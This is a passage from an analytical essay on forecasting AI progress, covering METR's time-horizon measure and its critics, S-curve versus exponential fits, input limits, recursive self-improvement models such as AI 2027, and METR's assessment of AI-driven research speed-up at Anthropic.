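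Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out a possible error of the second kind. The lengths of most of the long tasks are estimates, so if researchers systematically misjudge how long these tasks take, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, lists its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both horizons double every 131 days, screen-based work is about two years behind.

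This reasoning fails where human time doesn't predict what AI can do. OpenAI tested AI systems on SWE-Lancer, a set of 1,400 freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and the systems' success. Price should roughly track hours of work, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it made no difference. METR also found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. In such areas, the curve that defines a horizon is nearly flat, so a small change in success rates can change the horizon by a large factor. Knowing that a system has a long horizon there doesn't help much in predicting which tasks it can do.

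### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's method assumes that each doubling of a software task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with length.

They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A system that can do 3-minute tasks needs only a little improvement to do 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

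To check their version, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their estimates beat the standard ones on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of GPT-4's generation.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But their result is a reason to be careful with the shorter doubling times estimated from the trends since 2023 and 2024. Both trends begin with systems whose horizons were only a few minutes, so some of the early doublings may have been easier to achieve than later ones.

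A rough check suggests that this doesn't explain the recent pace. OpenAI's o1 was already past the easy stretch in December 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. From there to the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 100 days. Using the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives about 150 days, which is still faster than the trend since 2019. (Two points make a poor trend, so this only shows that growth continued after the easy stretch.)

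The finding matters more for the future, because to get from 12 hours to a working month, a system has to pass through lengths for which METR's suite had no tasks. Difficulty might rise slowly at those lengths, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or faster than before. We can't tell which from a smooth line through shorter tasks. METR prefers an exponential to an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but that evidence also covers only the lengths it has measured.

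### From test tasks to real work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other people, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work.

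Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can take over 12-hour assignments at work, but he goes too far in concluding that the chart is almost uninformative. A biased sample of testers mainly affects the level of the line, and Kwa and colleagues checked whether unrealistic tasks affect its slope. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. AI systems did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This is useful evidence, though even the messier half consisted of tasks that a computer could score.

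Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection because he disputes the slope. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the delay between test results and real work would keep growing, and no fixed correction to METR's dates would be enough. Five months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they deserve more weight than another automatically scored coding test because they concern the work that many forecasts are about.

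METR has begun to address both problems. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, for example, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

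Longer tasks will make a horizon of 167 hours easier to measure, but no easier to interpret. Kwa points out that most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's original tasks were all self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. He thinks the original tasks don't determine which is right, because none of them included any back-and-forth with a person. Anyone who uses the date of a one-month horizon to predict when a job will be automated has to decide separately what the horizon means, which adds to the uncertainty in the trend.

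## When an exponential trend stops

Every date calculated from METR's chart assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling. Sceptics often answer that all exponentials turn into S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off at a ceiling. As a case against early dates for AGI, the argument goes:

1. Every exponential in a finite world ends.
2. AI progress is exponential.
3. So AI progress will level off soon.

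The first premise holds for anything that uses up a limited supply. An epidemic, for example, slows down because it runs out of people to infect. But a time horizon doesn't use up a supply. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system able to do every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so METR's exponential could end with growth faster than exponential. The premise applies to AI progress only because companies build AI with limited money, chips and electricity.

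Whether progress is exponential depends partly on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons have curved sharply upwards. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the two graphs and concludes that they are essentially the same picture. METR's curve also becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Still, time horizons measured in hours have grown exponentially, and many forecasters extend that trend.

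Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that the trend will stop soon, because neither is about timing. Both were just as true in 2019, when the leading system's time horizon was two seconds, and that figure has since doubled more than 14 times. A sceptic also needs evidence that the ceiling is close, which could come from the shape of the curve so far or from knowing what drives the growth.

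### What a ceiling does to the curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. If E is the exponential that growth follows at first and L is the ceiling, the logistic h is

h = E(1 − h/L)

The gap between the two curves, as a share of E, is therefore h/L, the share of the ceiling that the logistic has reached. The logistic is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below at half the ceiling. The halfway point is the inflection point, where the yearly gains stop growing and start to shrink.

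METR's January time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. If that was a tenth of the ceiling, the ceiling would be about 53 hours, and a pure exponential would have reached 356 minutes by then. The 36-minute difference is tiny compared with an interval more than nine hours wide. Even if Opus 4.5 had been halfway to the ceiling, the exponential would have reached 640 minutes, still inside the interval.

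This comparison is a little unfair, because METR has measured a series of systems and its errors tend to shift them all in the same direction, so the series can show a bend that a single measurement can't. But even many early data points contain little information about the ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook generated noisy data from a logistic with a ceiling of 1 and asked standard software to recover it. With data from only the early part of the curve, the software failed to find an answer. It failed again with data up to the inflection point, and adding more points didn't help. When the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

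*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data show how fast something grows but contain almost no information about what will slow it down. After the inflection point, the reverse is true. The paper also describes a curve that is perfectly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Even unlimited, noise-free data from before the halfway point couldn't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

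People who fit an S-curve tend to get an inflection point close to the present and a ceiling about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect strong resistance to growth early on.

A ceiling also changes a forecast less than sceptics often assume, unless it is close to the target. If the ceiling is L, a logistic curve reaches level h later than the exponential by −log₂(1 − h/L) doublings. The table shows the delay in reaching a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

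| Ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1,670 hours | 20 days |
| 334 hours | 4 months |
| 186 hours | 14 months |
| 167 hours or less | Never gets there |

One forecaster might expect the length of tasks AI can complete to grow exponentially forever, while another expects it to follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,670 hours. They would give almost the same date for tasks that take a person a working month, but the second forecaster thinks AI will never complete tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours).

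### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that growth already appeared to be slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. METR had reported that the inflection point in its own S-curve fit was far in the future.

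Ge and colleagues don't report their curve's ceiling, but readers can estimate it, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which here falls in early June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. If the curve passed through roughly 110 minutes at the inflection point, its ceiling was about 220 minutes, or 3.7 hours. A more generous estimate uses the 3.6 hours that METR later gave for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and puts the ceiling at 7.2 hours.

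METR later measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well above both estimates. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, which is above the first estimate, and the lower end for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, which is above the second. The simple S-curve failed within about two months of the paper's release.

The 15 systems didn't include Opus 4.5, for which METR had already published a time horizon of 5.3 hours in January. Adding it would probably have moved the inflection point later.

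### Fitting hours or fitting logarithms

Ge and colleagues got a different answer from METR largely because they fitted their S-curve to raw time horizons, whereas METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of those horizons. Both methods minimize squared errors, but a fit to raw values treats an 18-minute error as equally bad for any system, while a fit to logarithms does the same for an error of a factor of two.

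Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 10 minutes instead of 3.5, and GPT-5's at 198 minutes instead of 216. On the raw scale, the squared error for GPT-5 is about eight times as large as the one for GPT-4. On the logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-4 is about 145 times as large as the one for GPT-5, because the curve is off by a factor of nearly three for GPT-4 and by only 9% for GPT-5.

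A fit to raw hours therefore depends mostly on the last few systems. Over a short period, those points lie near a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve. The fit can place the inflection among them because fitting the early systems badly adds little to the total error. A fit to logarithms, however, has to match all the doublings since 2019.

The logarithmic scale suits these data better. METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the time horizon, so an error of 18 minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 and trivial for Opus 4.6. A method that treats those errors as equal gives too much weight to the noisiest measurements.

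Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 in raw units, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They call this comparison unfair, acknowledging that they chose the S-curve to minimise this error while METR did not choose its line that way, and that they measured the error on the same data they used for fitting. Kwa and colleagues had avoided curves with more parameters for a related reason. With only 12 leading systems and an exponential that already fitted well, they thought a more flexible curve would be more likely to fit the noise.

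### Two S-curves multiplied together

The paper's second model is more interesting because it has a theory behind it. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, AI companies have trained models to reason through a problem step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

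Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues argue that one technology can take over as another slows, so that the product of their growth curves looks like a single exponential. They support this with a theorem about identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, all the curves grow exponentially and their growth rates add up. As each curve levels off, the product's growth rate falls, and after the last inflection the product levels off too.

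But that gives a line that keeps flattening on a logarithmic scale, while METR's line has become steeper since about 2024, so the theorem only weakly supports this account of recent progress. In the fitted model, reasoning contributes nothing before September 2024 and can then add a burst of growth, which avoids the problem.

Nobody has properly tested the model's main prediction. Only results from systems released after July 2026 can distinguish it from an exponential, and METR's original tasks can't measure horizons reliably above 16 hours. METR's November update, which found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, is some evidence against an early plateau. The model's predictions for the period before July were also probably too low, because they stayed close to METR's original trend, which Opus 4.6 far exceeded in February.

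Ge and colleagues acknowledge that continued exponential growth is plausible, that multiplying the two technologies is an assumption, and that progress depends on more than base ability and reasoning. Their stated aim is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract still includes the disclaimer that the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast. It also repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed.

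A fairer test is to fit each curve to early data and check it against later data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, used this method to compare eight curves on four measures of AI ability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On three of the four measures, progress had sped up, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

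This supports the claim that reasoning was a separate source of progress. It doesn't rule out that reasoning will level off, because none of the eight curves was an S-curve. Epoch AI found no speed-up on its fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers.

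### Forecasters who called the top too early

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential ends but argues that people are bad at predicting when. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued. Alexander puts the simple S-curve by Ge and colleagues first in his list of mistakes.

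Sandberg and colleagues add examples from other fields. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have announced an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper fitted an S-curve to COVID-19 cases and predicted a final total of about 14 million infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote about it the following year, the count was at least ten times that.

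These cases show that people often predict the end of a trend too early, but not how often, because Alexander picked them to make the point. One could also list trends that slowed sooner than extrapolation suggested, such as those Kay describes in materials, transport and drugs. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* offers a simpler comparison. If a fast-growing company such as Tesla kept up the growth of its best years for long enough, it would end up accounting for the entire world economy.

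Alexander himself gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that stopped. The record rose through several generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. So a series of S-curves can look like one long trend for decades and still end when no new technology arrives. Ge and colleagues expect the AI trend to end this way unless someone makes another breakthrough as important as reasoning.

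### Guessing from the age of a trend

If we know nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander proposes using Lindy's Law, according to which a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we are probably looking at the trend at a random point in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the second half, with less time left than has already passed. More generally, a trend that has lasted t years has this chance of lasting at least another s years:

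t / (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The median forecast is therefore that it will last another seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The rule's weak point is the choice of starting date. Alexander says the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, the first of which came out in September 2024. Counting from then, the trend was only 20 months old when he wrote, and the rule gives a 55% chance of another change within two years. The table applies both starting dates to the forecasts for METR's time horizon that assume a doubling time of 131 days, and shows the chance, as of May 2026, that the trend would last long enough for each forecast.

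| Forecast | Trend dated from 2019 | Trend dated from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Working month in June 2027 | 87% | 61% |
| Working year in September 2028 | 75% | 42% |

A change of shape could also be another speed-up, as it was in 2024, so these aren't chances of a slowdown.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. In Alexander's example, a passer-by reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, and the time of the passer-by's arrival has nothing to do with the geyser. But people pay attention to AI trends when progress has been unusually fast, and such a period may be closer to its end than a random one. Sandberg and colleagues cite published criticism of a similar rule by the physicist J. Richard Gott and advise caution in using it. Alexander also admits that he doesn't know what the probability distribution behind his 22% would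 mean for AI.

The rule would have done badly with aircraft speeds. Just before the last speed record, it would have given even odds that progress would continue for several more decades. One such miss doesn't refute the rule, since it always gives some probability to a trend ending early. But an engineer who knew the limits of the engines, or an economist who knew that nobody would pay for better ones, could have made a much better forecast.

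Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than relying on Lindy's Law, and he challenges sceptics to say which inputs they expect to run out. That is fair, but *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that people who extend the trend also need some account of what causes it and whether the cause will continue. For example, a car speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator, but it can't keep accelerating past the speed of light.

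### Which inputs run short, and when

AI companies have improved their systems partly by using far more of a few inputs, including computing power. Kwa and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2025, doubling every six to ten months. They doubt this computing power can grow by many more factors of ten within five years.

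We can estimate when an input will run short from how fast its use is growing and how much room is left. If its use doubles every d months and can grow at most R-fold from today, it runs short after

d × log₂ R months

If computing power can still grow 100-fold, for example, it reaches that limit in 40 months at the faster rate and 66 months at the slower one. If it can grow 1,000-fold, it takes 60 and 100 months. A tenfold error in estimating the remaining growth therefore moves the date by about two to three years. That is a large error, but far smaller than the errors people make when they estimate a ceiling from the early part of a curve.

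Spending is probably the easiest limit to estimate. Five more years at the same pace would multiply training compute by between 64 and about 1,000. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the computing power a dollar buys improves by 30% a year, a run five years from now would cost between $17 billion and $280 billion. A very large company could pay $17 billion, but $280 billion would be hard to justify without far more revenue than any AI company has yet earned. Growth could stop because the next increase is too expensive to justify, as happened with aircraft speed.

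Chips and power can run short even when there is money for them, because factories and power stations take years to build. This delay also makes the limits easier to predict, since a forecaster can compare the capacity that companies plan to build with the capacity needed for the trend to continue.

Limits on training data are harder to judge. Alexander notes that researchers keep inventing new ways to generate data when the supply looks too small, but nobody knows how long they can keep doing this.

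Inference cost, the cost of running a finished system, limits how useful a long time horizon is. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer paid about $144 an hour would have cost. Companies could therefore spend much more on each task and still save money. But if the cost relative to a person started at a tenth and doubled every year, AI would cost as much as a person in a little over three years. After that, employers could find it cheaper to hire people even if METR kept measuring longer time horizons.

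A shortage of one input doesn't have to stop progress, because others can partly replace it. Better algorithms, for instance, reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and extra work on algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. They also expect AI systems that help with AI research to speed up that growth.

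Some recent growth may have come from a change that companies can make only once. Kwa and colleagues suggest this about training models to take long sequences of actions, where the early gains may have been the easy ones. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute on reasoning and increases that amount tenfold each year. After two years, reasoning would use as much compute as all of the company's training did at the start. From about then on, compute for reasoning could grow only as fast as total training compute. If the total doubles every six to ten months, that is two- to fourfold a year. Progress would slow even though the company was still using more compute every year.

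Epoch AI's results are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. A single boost would have produced one jump, followed by a return to the old pace. Epoch AI found the jump, but it also found that reasoning models improved faster afterwards. However, progress would also look faster while companies were still shifting more of their computing power to reasoning, so data up to April 2026 can't rule out a later slowdown. The best evidence will come from models trained after that shift is complete. If they keep improving at the faster rate, something other than the shift must be driving progress.

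These limits matter more the further ahead a forecast looks. If computing power can still grow 100-fold, it won't run short before 2030, so a limit on computing power is a poor reason to reject a forecast for 2027 or 2028. A forecast for 2035 that simply assumes today's doubling time will continue is much weaker, because it depends on either computing power growing far more than 100-fold or some new source of progress.

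## Forecasts that AI will speed up its own development

If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next one sooner, and the doubling time will keep shrinking. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement or, in its most extreme form, an intelligence explosion. Forecasts that include it give some of the earliest dates for AGI, and those dates depend heavily on how strong the forecaster assumes the effect is.

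### The argument and the evidence it needs

Good gave an early version of the argument in 1965. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, he proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. No program has to rewrite its own code for this to happen. Today's version goes:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. This makes AI research as a whole go faster.
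3. Faster research produces AI that is better at AI research.
4. Each improvement speeds up research by more than it adds to the difficulty of the next improvement.
5. So AI progress will keep accelerating.

Company records of who or what did each piece of work could show that AI is doing a growing share. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a growing share alone doesn't demonstrate sustained improvement.

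Time saved on one task may not shorten the whole project, so showing that research as a whole is faster requires measuring the whole effort. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. A commenter on a post by Kwa similarly argues that if researchers spend half their time on things other than code, and more code can't replace those things, their output could at most double even if coding took no time.

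The gains from faster research could also be narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems could get better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at other valuable work.

The growing difficulty of research is the hardest part to measure. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up if more contributors work in parallel, so faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* sets a stricter test, which requires a system to help build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger one with the same resources. These gains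 must also continue from one system to the next.

Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research a third faster, but each new doubling needs 20% more research than the last. Each doubling then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.33 = 0.9 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If each doubling needs a third more research, they all take the same time and growth is exponential. If each needs 50% more, each takes about 12% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI keeps making research faster.

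### What shrinking doublings do to a forecast

Growth is superexponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking. The model behind *AI 2027* included a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

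As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling, but never reaches it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within 45 months. The table starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, as the model did.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
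| 5 | 8 hours | 18 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 months | 90 months |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 43 months | 135 months |

The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that a Reddit user ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That change requires 36 more doublings, which would add over 13 years under plain exponential growth. Yet the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder in the simulations was still mid-2026.

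The size of the reduction matters much more. The limit is the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so a 5% reduction gives 90 months and a 15% reduction gives 30.

A real process can't fit infinitely many doublings into 45 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

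But removing the infinity may not change the early dates. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because companies need that long to train and test a new model. Under the 10% rule, this limit first matters at the 16th doubling, when the horizon is already about four working years, so the dates for any milestones below that level stay the same.

### The critique of AI 2027's model

titotal is a computational physicist who went through the model's code. Its target was a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Eli Lifland assumed that this would take an 80% time horizon of ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic assumed 1.5 months. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to the superexponential curve.

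The write-up gave little reason for choosing 10%, and the simulations didn't vary it, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. One argument in its favour was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because long tasks need few extra skills. titotal doubts this, since AI systems learn from examples and there are fewer examples of year-long projects. Neither side had data, and Nguyen and Fithian's later estimates of difficulty don't settle the question because METR's original suite had no tasks that long.

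The model also shortened every curve to account for help from AI, so even the curve labelled exponential was superexponential, and the superexponential curve sped up for two reasons. titotal ran this adjustment backwards and found it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

The critique's strongest evidence is a pair of curves that both fit METR's data closely. Each has three adjustable parameters and grows faster than an exponential, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, a good fit to the past can't show which forecast to believe.

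Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and, by titotal's account, conceded several points. He agreed to remove an argument about companies releasing models sooner after training, which actually pointed towards slower growth. He also agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. A revised model treated the 10% figure as uncertain.

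The team said in its defense that it preferred a second, more complicated model, in which those assumptions mattered less. titotal replied that this model reused most of the first one. The second model was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, but in the code the forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would match the best humans on the benchmark. Lifland said that the curve had informed those dates.

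The critique is right about the model's structure, but later data have weakened one of its smaller objections. titotal objected that the team had started from the recent doubling time of 4.5 months instead of the long-term trend. The best 80% horizon took 14 months to rise from 15 minutes in February 2025 to three hours in April 2026. Under the 10% rule, that rise would take 14 months before any adjustment for AI's help. It would take 16 months under a plain exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time, and 25 months with METR's original doubling time of about seven months.

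These results support the faster starting pace but provide almost no evidence for or against the 10% rule, since a two-month difference is well within METR's noise. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before the three-hour result, scored only about 70 minutes, which is below both faster curves.

### How the model changed

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts an automated coder instead of a superhuman coder. AI reaches the automated coder milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then estimates how AI takes over "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments.

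The new model still used METR's time horizons to estimate how much progress was needed to reach an automated coder. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* called this method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about how superexponential the trend is, and different assumptions can lead to vastly different dates. This is close to what titotal had argued.

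The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. It subtracts one from the uplift to get the extra speed, then estimates how quickly that doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the extra speed is 0.5, so one doubling makes them twice as fast and the next makes them three times as fast. This measure is closer to the feedback loop than METR's test tasks are, but it is hard to estimate without relying on engineers' impressions of their own speed.

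### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, AI 2027, and later grading put it at 70–90%. The scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 70–90%, between about June and December 2027.

These averages combine very different measures. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the 65% figure mostly reflects measures not directly related to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI company revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but uplift was at only 17%. A defender of the scenario replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

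Uplift matters most for the scenario's main claim, since progress in it speeds up in 2027 only because AI helps with research. A scenario could predict data centres and revenue exactly and still be wrong about this feedback loop. A single average score would hide that error, so a grader should score the feedback loop separately.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision.

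Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. A newer model might rate the same work higher than an older one would, and any model might overrate work by another version of itself. Human researchers could check for this by rating a random sample without seeing the model's scores. Only a very large rating error could explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but a smaller one could easily change how fast the rise appears to be.

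Even if the index is accurate, a 26% share is compatible with a modest speed-up. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, but the index doesn't measure how much.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

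METR's staff had access to the private version and published two documents on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

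They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Their main evidence was the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

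Something other than AI assistance could have caused the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up but considered that number very uncertain. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

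The table shows the speed-up due to AI for different overall speed-ups that Bot Mutiny reports, assuming that 80% guess is right.

| Basis of the estimate | Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest figure from other ways of analysing the data | 2.9 | 2.5 |

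METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the true figure is closer to 1.4, the result is less surprising. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

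Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff in informal polls said AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report from the company, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed the questions.

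Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

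### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of progress without accelerating it further. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

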